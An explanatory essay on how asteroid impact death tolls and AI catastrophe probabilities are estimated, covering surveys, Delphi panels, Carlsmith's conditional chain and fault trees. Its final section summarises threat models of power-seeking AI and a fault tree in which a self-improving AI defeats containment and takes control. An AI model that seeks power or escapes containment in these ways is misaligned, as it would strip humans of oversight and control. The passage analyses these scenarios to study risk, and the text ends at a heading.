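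For wind, they used the scale that classifies tornadoes by damage. At the third-highest category, they assumed that the wind would harm 80% of people outdoors and 30% of people indoors, and that 30% of those harmed outdoors and 20% of those harmed indoors would die, which gives an overall death rate of 10%. As a check, they took the 2.1% death rate in a zone with similar winds during a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and multiplied it by 3 because an unforeseen impact would come without warning, and by 1.5 because houses elsewhere are weaker. The result is a little over 9%, close to their estimate, but most of it comes from the adjustments.

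The wind curve is least reliable at low speeds. It gives a death rate of 0.2% even in still air, so it needs a cutoff to avoid predicting thousands of deaths in any large city far from the explosion.

Rumpf and colleagues tested the models on a 50-meter asteroid exploding over Berlin and estimated 1.18 million deaths, with best and worst cases about 35% lower and higher. For a 200-meter asteroid they estimated 3.5 million deaths, with a spread of only 4% to 5%. The range is narrower because almost everyone close to a large explosion dies whichever curve the researchers choose. It leaves out uncertainty about the blast and heat themselves, so it doesn't show that scientists understand larger impacts better.

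Modeling these effects still improves on simpler methods. *On the Influence of Impact Effect Modelling* (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2016) compares two estimates of how 69 real asteroids distribute risk among countries. One assumes that an impact kills everyone in the map square it hits and nobody else, and the other includes blast, heat and other physical effects. Populous countries faced the most risk in both estimates, but individual countries' shares of the risk differed significantly.

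### What Chelyabinsk can confirm

The explosion near Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 was a rare chance to test these models on a populated area. In the following weeks, researchers visited 50 villages to record broken windows. Popova, Jenniskens and colleagues (2013), in *Chelyabinsk Airburst, Damage Assessment, Meteorite Recovery and Characterization*, modeled the shock wave and reproduced the shape of the damaged area, which extended more than 100 km from the asteroid's path. The number of damaged houses per inhabitant fell with distance at about the same rate as the calculated pressure, although the margin of error was wide. This supports the models' blast physics, at least for small asteroids that explode at high altitude.

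The match is less exact than it seems, because researchers did not know precisely what pressure breaks a window. In *The Chelyabinsk airburst shockwave*, Popova, Shuvalov and colleagues got reasonable results for energies from 300 to 520 kilotons and breaking pressures from 500 to 1,000 pascals. A weaker explosion with fragile glass can leave much the same damage as a stronger one with tougher glass.

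Chelyabinsk provides less evidence about harm to people. More than a thousand people asked for medical help, and the highest rate in any district was 0.16%. *Study of injuries from the Chelyabinsk airburst event* (2018) confirmed that injuries were more common near the asteroid's path, but found that the type of injury, such as cuts or bruises, did not depend on distance. Nobody died, so the event cannot be used to test the part of a vulnerability curve that matters most for estimating a death toll.

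It is not a good test of PAIR's weights either. PAIR's lowest damage level begins at 1 psi, or about 6,900 pascals, which is roughly seven to fourteen times the pressure that broke windows in the Chelyabinsk models. PAIR would therefore leave out many people hurt by flying glass in such an event. The 0.16% rate also does not show that PAIR's 10% is too high, because the 10% applies to much stronger blasts.

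### Which uncertainties matter most

Coates, Wheeler and Dotson (2025), in *Uncertainty Effects from an Asteroid Risk Assessment Perspective*, measured how much PAIR's range of results shrinks as astronomers learn more. They used the fictional asteroid from the 2025 exercise and compared the effect of its diameter with the effects of its entry angle and location.

| If astronomers learned exactly | Range of damage distances would shrink by | Range of people affected would shrink by |
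|---|---|---|
| The diameter | 70% | 31% |
| The entry angle (for damage) or location (for people) | 27% | 64% |

The size of the damaged area depends most on the asteroid's diameter, which largely determines the impact energy, but the number of people affected depends most on location because the same blast could hit a city or a desert. In the exercise, a measurement by the Webb telescope cut the estimated maximum energy from about 21,700 megatons to 716. The maximum number of people affected fell only from 6.7 million to 5.1 million, since the asteroid could still hit a crowded area. A spacecraft flyby and further tracking then narrowed the impact location to Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the maximum fell to 1.3 million people.

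These percentages are not general rules. If astronomers had narrowed the location without the size measurements from Webb and the flyby, the maximum would have stayed at 6.4 million, because a very large asteroid hitting there could still have affected many people. Each range also runs from the lowest to the highest simulated value, so a few extreme cases can change the result. Coates and colleagues expect the overall pattern to hold for other asteroids, but they tested only one scenario.

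The ranking covers only inputs that further observation could improve. Coates and colleagues left out the settings that control how an asteroid breaks up, because no observation in the exercise would narrow their range. They also used the same damage weights in every run, so the study cannot show how much those choices matter.

### Where the model stops

NASA limits PAIR's count to people harmed directly by blast, heat, tsunami or worldwide effects. The count excludes damage to infrastructure and any further hazards those effects cause. Someone just outside the 1 psi line who loses electricity, clean water and the nearest hospital does not count as affected. PAIR also does not estimate economic losses or how governments would respond.

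Chelyabinsk had a mild version of these effects. The shaking briefly interrupted electricity and mobile phone service in one district and gas supplies in several others, and the explosion caused $33 million in damage. 2026 PDC27 would have about 50 times as much energy.

PAIR also uses data on where people lived in 2020, although the impact would come in 2038, after 12 years of warning. In the most crowded simulated case, 7.9 million people live inside the damaged area. Evacuating all of them in time would reduce the number counted as affected to almost zero, even though millions would have left their homes and might have nothing to return to.

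## Where do estimates of a global asteroid catastrophe come from?

An airburst damages a limited area, so analysts can use a model to count the people who live there. A much larger impact would also fill the upper atmosphere with dust and cool the whole planet, and most of its victims would die of hunger far from the crater. No impact in recorded history has caused such a famine, so analysts have no death rates to scale up. The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison made the first comprehensive estimate in 1994, and asteroid researchers still cite it.

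### The kill curve

Chapman and Morrison drew a "kill curve", which gives the expected number of deaths for an asteroid of any size. The physicist Mark Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, explains that they combined two estimates. For smaller asteroids, they scaled up the effects of nuclear weapons. Above a threshold of about 1.5 km, they assumed that an impact would kill at least a quarter of the world's population, and that the largest impacts would kill everyone.

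Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, show how the first part works. An explosion over Tunguska, in Siberia, flattened a forest in 1908, and they assumed that a blast strong enough to fell trees would also destroy many buildings. The destroyed area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. With an average of 0.2 people per hectare of land, the number of deaths is:

N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

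Here *Y* is the energy in megatons. A 10,000-megaton impact on land would kill about 930,000 people on average, and a 500,000-megaton impact about 13 million. An asteroid roughly 1.5 km wide would release 500,000 megatons, which is also their threshold for a global catastrophe. At that threshold, the second rule applies and gives 1.5 billion deaths, about 120 times as many. Morrison and colleagues warned that the real change might be gradual, and drew the transition as a range of energies.

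To get an annual risk, they multiplied the deaths from each size of impact by its frequency:

| Type of impact | Average interval | Deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Tunguska | a few centuries | 14,000 | tens |
| At the global threshold | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| Like the one that ended the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

An impact that killed a quarter of the roughly 5.6 billion people alive in 1994 would have caused 1.4 billion deaths. One such impact every 500,000 years would average 2,800 deaths a year, or 3,000 using the chapter's figure of 1.5 billion deaths. Impacts near the threshold for global catastrophe account for most of the total because smaller ones kill too few people and larger ones are too rare. Tsunamis might add hundreds of deaths a year, though Morrison and colleagues considered that figure very uncertain.

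They estimated that a person's lifetime chance of dying from an impact, including from a resulting tsunami, was about 1 in 20,000. For an average American, that was higher than the chance of dying in an earthquake, a flood or a severe storm.

### Where the threshold came from

The threshold depends on how much dust it takes to ruin the world's harvests. Dust in the stratosphere blocks sunlight, and cooling of a few degrees over many months would cut crop yields sharply. Few countries store a year's worth of food, so mass starvation could follow.

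Morrison and colleagues relied on calculations by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and coworkers. In a 100,000-megaton impact, dust would affect the climate about as much as the eruption of Tambora did in 1815, with crop losses across at least one region. In a million-megaton impact, less than 1% of sunlight would get through, which would cause freezing and crop failure worldwide. Toon's group called the energies in between a grey area, and Morrison and colleagues chose a value near the upper end of that range.

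This physics supports the claim that a large impact would darken the sky, but the death toll is an assumption. Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a quarter of humanity, then assigned that many deaths to an impact at the threshold. They acknowledged that the indirect deaths followed "by definition" and that society's resilience to such a shock was very difficult to estimate. The 1.5 billion deaths are therefore an input to the calculation, though a reader who sees only the figure of 3,000 deaths a year could easily mistake them for a result.

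The threshold was also uncertain. Morrison and colleagues allowed that the energy could be ten times higher or lower, which corresponds to asteroids from just under 1 km to just under 4 km wide. Across that range, a person's lifetime risk runs from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* gives the range in the 1994 paper as 0.5 to 3 km.

### What happens if the threshold moves

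If the threshold were 3 km instead of 1.5 km, a global catastrophe would come about once in 2.6 million years, and its 1.4 billion deaths would average about 530 a year. Doubling an asteroid's width multiplies its energy by eight, and at the background rate used in the Palermo scale, impacts with at least eight times the energy are about 5.3 times rarer.

Large asteroids may be rarer than that. Boslough estimates that 5 km asteroids hit about once every 30 million years. Interpolating between that rate and one impact every 500,000 years for 1.5 km asteroids gives an average of about 260 deaths a year if the threshold for global catastrophe is 3 km. The blast formula adds about 40 deaths a year caused directly by asteroids between 1.5 and 3 km wide. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 km therefore cuts the estimate to between a tenth and a fifth of the original.

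The kill curve still led to a clear recommendation to find the largest asteroids first. In 1998 NASA received a directive to discover 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometer, which are also the easiest to find because they are the brightest. Boslough estimates the remaining risk from all impacts at about 100 deaths a year and describes the reduction as an order of magnitude. The drop from 3,000 to 100 is a factor of 30, so revised estimates of the asteroid population or of impact damage presumably account for part of the difference.

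The surveys also made the threshold for a global catastrophe matter more. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council used an estimate of 91 deaths a year. In *Minority Opinion*, a dissent printed with the committee's report, Boslough (2010) objected that this was an upper bound. About half of the estimated deaths came from impacts above the global threshold, and the estimate assumed a threshold well below the 3 km that Boslough considered most likely.

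By then, according to the asteroid researcher Alan Harris, surveys had found every near-Earth object wider than 3 km except comets on very long orbits. With a 3 km threshold, the best estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid that century was therefore zero. With a 1.5 km threshold, about 30 dangerous objects were still undiscovered, and the chance was 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. Before the surveys, the choice of threshold had changed the estimate by only a factor of five to ten.

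### NASA's model of worldwide effects

PAIR's rule for worldwide effects uses a table that a NASA panel, the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team, produced in 2003. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2023), in *Asteroid Impact Risk Across Transitional Hazard Regimes*, give the values, some of which are shown here:

| Impact energy (megatons) | Lowest share of humanity affected | Nominal share | Highest share |
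|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 200,000 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 600,000 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 million | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 million | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 80 million | 70% | 90% | 100% |

For each simulated impact, PAIR draws a share at random between the lowest and highest values, with shares near the nominal value most likely. Once a column rises above zero, it increases by ten percentage points each time the energy roughly doubles. This regular progression is a convenient rule that harvests and societies are very unlikely to follow.

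In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, NASA analysts Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) described the part of their model that covers global effects as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". They also found that these effects dominate the long-term risk from asteroids, so the total depends most on the least supported part of the calculation.

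Mathias and colleagues then tested how much each assumption matters. They moved the curve toward lower or higher energies, and they made it steeper or flatter while keeping its middle, lower end or upper end fixed. Each time, they recalculated the annual probability that an impact would affect at least a given number of people. The energy at which worldwide effects begin mattered most.

Smaller impacts are much more common, so if worldwide effects begin at a lower energy, the model counts a large group of relatively frequent impacts as global disasters. The energy needed to affect a given share of humanity, such as 10%, is 16 times as high in the highest column of NASA's table as in the lowest. At the Palermo background rate, the average number of people affected is about nine times as high using the lowest column as using the highest.

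Wheeler and colleagues applied the same table to a fictional asteroid from the 2023 planetary defense exercise. At discovery, it could have been from 150 to 2,000 meters wide, with an energy of up to 160,000 megatons. Only 6% of the simulated impacts had worldwide effects, but those effects added about 24 million people to the average number affected, compared with 580,000 for blast and heat and 54,000 for tsunamis.

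The nominal share of the world's population in NASA's table is zero for every energy in that exercise. All 24 million therefore came from the possibility that worldwide effects are worse than the nominal estimate. At the highest energy, PAIR drew shares between 0% and about 20%, with zero the most likely. The average of such a distribution is a third of its maximum, which here is 6.7%, or about 520 million of the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020. This is close to the average of about 500 million that Wheeler and colleagues reported for the largest asteroids.

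They found "huge uncertainty" for asteroids between 1,000 and 1,600 meters wide, where worldwide effects begin in the model, and called for simulations of impacts in that range. Wheeler and colleagues also acknowledged that damage on this scale is at the limits of what current tools can model. In 2019 Mathias and colleagues listed linking the starting point for worldwide effects to impact physics as a next step, but the table was still in use in 2023. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) still cites Chapman and Morrison's 1994 paper and a 1997 review by Toon for the global effects of an impact.

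### What climate simulations add

Climate models can calculate how much an impact would cool the Earth, replacing one of these assumptions. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, Dai and Timmermann (2025) simulated a strike by an asteroid like Bennu, which is about 500 meters wide and has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. Their model includes the oceans, vegetation, crops and atmospheric chemistry. They added between 100 and 400 million tons of fine dust to the upper atmosphere and followed the effects for four simulated years.

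| Dust (million tons) | Greatest drop in average global temperature |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6°C |
| 200 | 2.7°C |
| 300 | 3.4°C |
| 400 | 4.0°C |

With 400 million tons of dust, global rainfall fell by up to 15% and the ozone layer thinned by up to 32%. Plant growth fell by as much as 36% on land and 25% in the sea. More than 90% of the dust had settled after two years, but the cooling lasted for more than four.

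Global crop yields fell by about half at their seasonal low in late spring and early summer, mainly because of losses in East Asia. Yields rose in autumn because western Europe produced more. Ocean plankton recovered within months, then exceeded normal levels in some regions where the dust supplied iron that the water lacked. Dai and Timmermann suggest that these blooms could ease food shortages for several years.

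IBS Center for Climate Physics' *Scientists simulate asteroid collision effects on climate and plants* presents the 4°C cooling as the most intense scenario for an asteroid of about 500 meters. The study itself gives asteroid sizes from 465 to 739 meters for its four amounts of dust. These sizes are consistent with scaling down by volume from an upper estimate of about a billion tons of dust for a 1 km asteroid. On that basis, a 500-meter asteroid would produce about 125 million tons, close to the mildest scenario, and 4°C of cooling would require an asteroid more than 700 meters wide.

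Even the largest of these asteroids would have too little energy to cause worldwide effects according to NASA's table. With the density and speed of the fictional asteroid 2026 PDC27, a 739-meter asteroid would have an energy of about 18,000 megatons, and the table's threshold for worldwide effects is 40,000 megatons. If Dai and Timmermann are right about the cooling, that threshold is probably too high, and it is the assumption that affects the estimated risk most.

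But the amount of dust is poorly known. Researchers estimated it by scaling down from the layer of debris left by the far larger asteroid that ended the dinosaurs. Dai and Timmermann used the upper end of that estimate, which may exaggerate the cooling, but they left out soot from fires and sulfur from the rocks at the impact site, both of which would make the cooling stronger and longer. They simulated only impacts on land, although about 70% of the Earth's surface is ocean, where an asteroid of this size would mostly throw up water vapor. Their model became unstable with more than 500 million tons of dust, so they could not simulate the upper estimate for a 1 km asteroid.

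A better estimate of the cooling would still not give a death toll, because deaths also depend on how governments and households respond. Suppose the world's harvest falls by a quarter for two years. Most people might survive if governments ration food, keep trading and give people the grain that would have fed livestock. With the same cooling and the same harvest, people in importing countries could starve if exporting countries stop selling abroad and households hoard, even while other countries have food to spare.

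Dai and Timmermann did not model trade, hoarding, conflict or recovery. Their institute plans to study human responses with agent-based models, which simulate individual people and their search for food. Those models will represent early humans, who did not depend on global shipping or grain markets.

### Baum's survey of the human consequences

Baum's 2018 survey found the same imbalance across the asteroid literature. Researchers generally recognized that the human consequences were a major source of uncertainty but mainly studied the physical and environmental effects.

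Studies covered the direct consequences of an impact better than the indirect ones. They described direct medical effects, such as blast injuries, relatively well. They treated deaths from a changed global environment much more crudely, mostly by assuming a global catastrophe threshold. They left out some consequences altogether, including the possibility that an asteroid explosion could accidentally start a nuclear war.

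The threshold thus replaces a long chain of human events with a single diameter. The calculation leaves out food stocks, transport, prices and public order, though whether people eat after the harvest fails depends on them. It is also uncertain whether the survivors would recover, and Baum's institute argues that this uncertainty can be a reason to give catastrophes with survivors a similar priority to extinction.

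Baum concluded that the threshold for global catastrophe is deeply uncertain and "may not even exist". Boslough agrees that it may not correspond to a definite size. An asteroid could start firestorms or release large amounts of greenhouse gas if it hit one place, but might have little effect on the rest of the world if it fell into a deep ocean basin. The effects also depend on the season. In Dai and Timmermann's simulations, dust from a January impact cooled the northern continents more than dust from a June impact.

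Differences between societies make the threshold even less precise. The same impact would do more harm after two bad harvests than after two good ones, and more during a war than in peacetime. A large asteroid might therefore cause no collapse in good conditions, while a smaller one might cause one in bad conditions. Analysts could still estimate the chance of a collapse at each size, but they would need to know how societies respond, which the threshold let them avoid. Because of this uncertainty, Baum proposed setting limits for action far below the usual threshold.

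### An explosion mistaken for an attack

Nuclear war is the clearest example of how a small asteroid could cause harm out of proportion to its size. An object only a few meters wide can explode in the atmosphere with the energy of a nuclear weapon. If a government mistook the explosion for an attack and retaliated, the war could kill far more people than the asteroid.

Chapman and Morrison left this danger out of their kill curve, although researchers already knew about it. Morrison and colleagues discussed it in 1993, but found no public record of such an explosion adding to international tension during the Cold War. They noted that surveillance satellites could identify natural explosions, though many countries with emerging nuclear programs did not have access to the data.

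In October 2002, Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Strategic Command warned Congress about the 30 or so objects that strike the upper atmosphere each year. He said that as more states acquired nuclear weapons, all countries needed to be able to tell these impacts from nuclear detonations (Acronym Institute, 2002). According to SpaceNews, he also said that India and Pakistan had no sensors that could do this. The United States had such sensors, but needed several weeks to share the data.

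*Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (Baum, 2021) documents seven incidents between 1990 and 2018, about one every four years, in which an impact prompted some kind of military reaction. If 1 in 120,000 such incidents led to a nuclear war, these wars would occur about once every 500,000 years, as often as impacts at Chapman and Morrison's threshold. Now that surveys have found most of the large asteroids, an even smaller chance per incident would make accidental war the greater danger.

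Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower than 1 in 120,000. A military reaction can be as mild as an inquiry, and seven incidents without a war are too few to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million. The risk depends more on relations between governments and on their warning systems than on anything astronomers could measure. But nobody has argued that the probability is zero, and an estimate that omits the risk treats it as zero.

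### What humanity's survival shows

Some scholars argue that natural catastrophes cannot pose much risk, because humanity has survived them for about 200,000 years. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets out the reasoning with a formula for events that have never happened:

P = 1 ÷ (3n)

Here *n* is the number of years without the event. For 200,000 years without extinction, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 600,000 a year, or roughly 0.2% per thousand years. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, so the formula gives 0.4% a year. By this reasoning, human technology could be far more dangerous than asteroids or volcanoes.

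Baum objects that the long record concerns the extinction of the species and is little guide to the collapse of modern civilization. The formula gives a chance of collapse of up to 1 in 30,000 a year when applied to the roughly 10,000 years that civilization has existed, and up to 1 in 600 a year when applied to the two centuries of industrial society. These figures show how much less reassuring a short record is, but they are not realistic estimates of the danger.

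Large impacts have been about equally frequent throughout human history, but the population they would hit has changed. Axel Timmermann, who worked on the Bennu simulations, estimates that medium-sized asteroids strike every 100,000 to 200,000 years, so early humans may have lived through one or more. Unlike people today, they did not depend on international food trade. Baum considers it plausible that our ancestors survived many impacts large enough to bring down a civilization like ours.

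This reasoning removes a source of reassurance, but it does not show that modern societies are more fragile. Unlike early humans, they can store grain, send food to other continents and search for asteroids before they hit. Known impact rates also limit the risk. Even if every medium-sized impact caused a collapse, Timmermann's estimate would mean at most one collapse every 100,000 years. We cannot infer from human survival since the Stone Age how far below that limit the true risk is.

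### Boslough's case for counting deaths

Boslough accepts most of these doubts but still defends average deaths per year as a measure of asteroid risk. A large disaster would destroy irreplaceable things and could lead to famine, disease, migration and war. These losses might outweigh all the others, but nobody can predict or price them. Boslough concludes that planners need a proxy, and calls average deaths per year "both flawed and confusing" but relatively easy to estimate. It also counts every life equally, wherever the person lives.

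Measuring the risk in money would be more contentious than counting lives, because it requires putting a price on each life. In 2015 the British astronomer Martin Rees suggested that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. The estimate assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, that each life was worth several million dollars, and that recovery would cost ten years of world output. At $3 million a life and $100 trillion a year in output, the total loss is $4,000 trillion, or $1 billion a year for one impact every four million years. But Boslough notes that migrant rescues in the Mediterranean in 2014 cost only about $1,000 per life saved, and that the European Union then cut their funding.

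If humanity has infinite value, any chance of extinction is an infinite expected loss, and the calculation would justify spending everything on prevention. Boslough avoids this problem by asking which action would reduce the risk most. In a thought experiment, three revolvers are about to fire. One has six rounds and points at a person's phone, another has three and points at the person's foot, and the last has one and points at the person's head. If the person can afford to remove only one round, it should be the one aimed at the head, and the person can decide this without putting a price on life.

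Chapman and Morrison could have been badly wrong about the threshold for a global catastrophe without changing their advice. Even with a threshold of 3 km, large impacts would have caused hundreds of deaths a year on average, compared with tens for impacts like Tunguska. Large asteroids were also easier to find. Searching for them first made sense at any plausible threshold, so the quality of the famine estimate hardly affected that decision.

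Now that most of the largest asteroids have been found, governments face a harder choice: whether to search for smaller ones, prepare food reserves or reduce the chance of a nuclear false alarm. They can't use the average of about 100 deaths a year to rank these options, because it relies on an assumed threshold for the famine and leaves out the false alarm.

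## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

The chance of an impact is the best-supported part of an asteroid risk estimate, and the death toll is the least supported. For AI catastrophe, even the probability is poorly supported, because there are no past cases to count and no equation predicts how developers, governments and future AI systems will behave. Every published figure therefore depends partly on someone's judgement. The methods differ mainly in whose judgement analysts use and how they organize it.

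### Surveys

The simplest method is to ask a large group of people for a number. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

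That question had no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years. Either most respondents expected any disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the date. Both figures are now three years old and predate much of the recent progress in AI.

Results also depend on who answers. An audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk* suggests several reasons for the gap, including the audience's prior interest in the subject, a change in the wording, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The two averages alone are not enough to determine how much each of these mattered.

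Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many gave no timeframe. Some meant extinction and others a permanent loss of human power, so two people who both say 20% may expect different futures.

Even the format of a question can change the answer. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a test in which researchers asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000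 times lower. At least one of these medians must be wildly wrong. Specialists may be harder to sway, but they too have to put a number on something they have never observed.

### Delphi panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public.

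*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once for a world with no new AI safeguards and once for a world that adopts practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

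| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | 95% confidence interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. A headline on the team's own website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution and states that the 18 risks "carry"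 such a probability.

Readers also cannot add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 described the same possible event, that chance would be 10%. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the top two, and the experts did not estimate a combined probability.

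The panel was not a random sample either. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part, while others volunteered. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers, especially about their own specialty.

### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament adds rewards for accuracy. The largest so far on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how it brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants spent several months trying to change each other's minds.

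Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored until then, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. The organizers therefore rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This works if careful thought brings people closer to the truth, and if the truth is the best guide to what others will answer. If everyone shares a mistake, participants score best by predicting that mistake.

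The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them answered 1% or less. Hardly anyone changed their mind, even though the organizers paid for persuasive arguments.

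### Chains of conditional probabilities

Some analysts divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith's concern is that these systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal.

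| What happens by 2070 | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
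| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Neither figure covers misuse by people or any other disaster in which AI systems do not seek power.

A critic can disagree with one step in the table and recalculate the total. Someone who now considers the first step certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. This assumes the other probabilities stay the same, but if the systems arrived early, there would be less time to make them safe.

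Small changes to the probability of each step also have a large combined effect. Raising every step by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a claim is 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size in either direction produce results that differ by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

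The method can also push estimates down. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, Trump's overall chance would have been 16%.

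Carlsmith warned of the same problem. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They may also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, in which case each added step lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. A catastrophe could also happen without every step on the list, so Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two. He tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he had chosen its probabilities to be consistent with the longer version.

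### Fault trees

A fault tree can include many routes to disaster, while a chain has only one. Engineers devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study a missile launch system, and the nuclear industry later adopted them. Analysts start with an unwanted outcome and work backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, every cause must occur, and if the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply. At an OR gate, one cause is enough. For example, if two independent projects each have a 10% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

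Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Six conditions must all hold:

- Such self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can begin it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
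- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities. They considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought estimating them properly would take substantial research. Their analysis instead shows where a safeguard could interrupt the path to disaster. Blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent this particular catastrophe, but one that doesn't involve self-improving AI could still occur.

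Calculating the probability that several safeguards all fail requires knowing how their failures are related. Suppose an AI company uses three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together 12.5% of the time. If a single trick defeats all of them, they fail together 50% of the time. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves have failed, alone and together, but no such records exist for containing a superintelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that current analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for choosing safeguards or setting limits on risk.

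### Reference classes

A forecaster can also start from how often similar events have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, the driver's reference class, have accidents. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Each resembles part of the problem, but none involved a technology that might act against its makers.

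One familiar shortcut for estimating the yearly chance of an event that has never happened is 1 ÷ (3n), where n is the number of years without one. For an AI catastrophe, this formula gives about 0.5% a year if we count from 1956, when researchers founded AI as a field, and 8% if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Both estimates rest on the same evidence, that no catastrophe has occurred, and they differ only because of the starting date.

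Even plentiful data do not solve the problem if they cover only small events. titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were steadily rarer. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths and the extension covers another seven. Over that range, changing the slope of the trend line by 0.5 would change the estimate about 3,000-fold. Records of deaths caused by today's AI would be even less useful, since the systems that worry people most do not exist yet.

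### How the definition and the date change the answer
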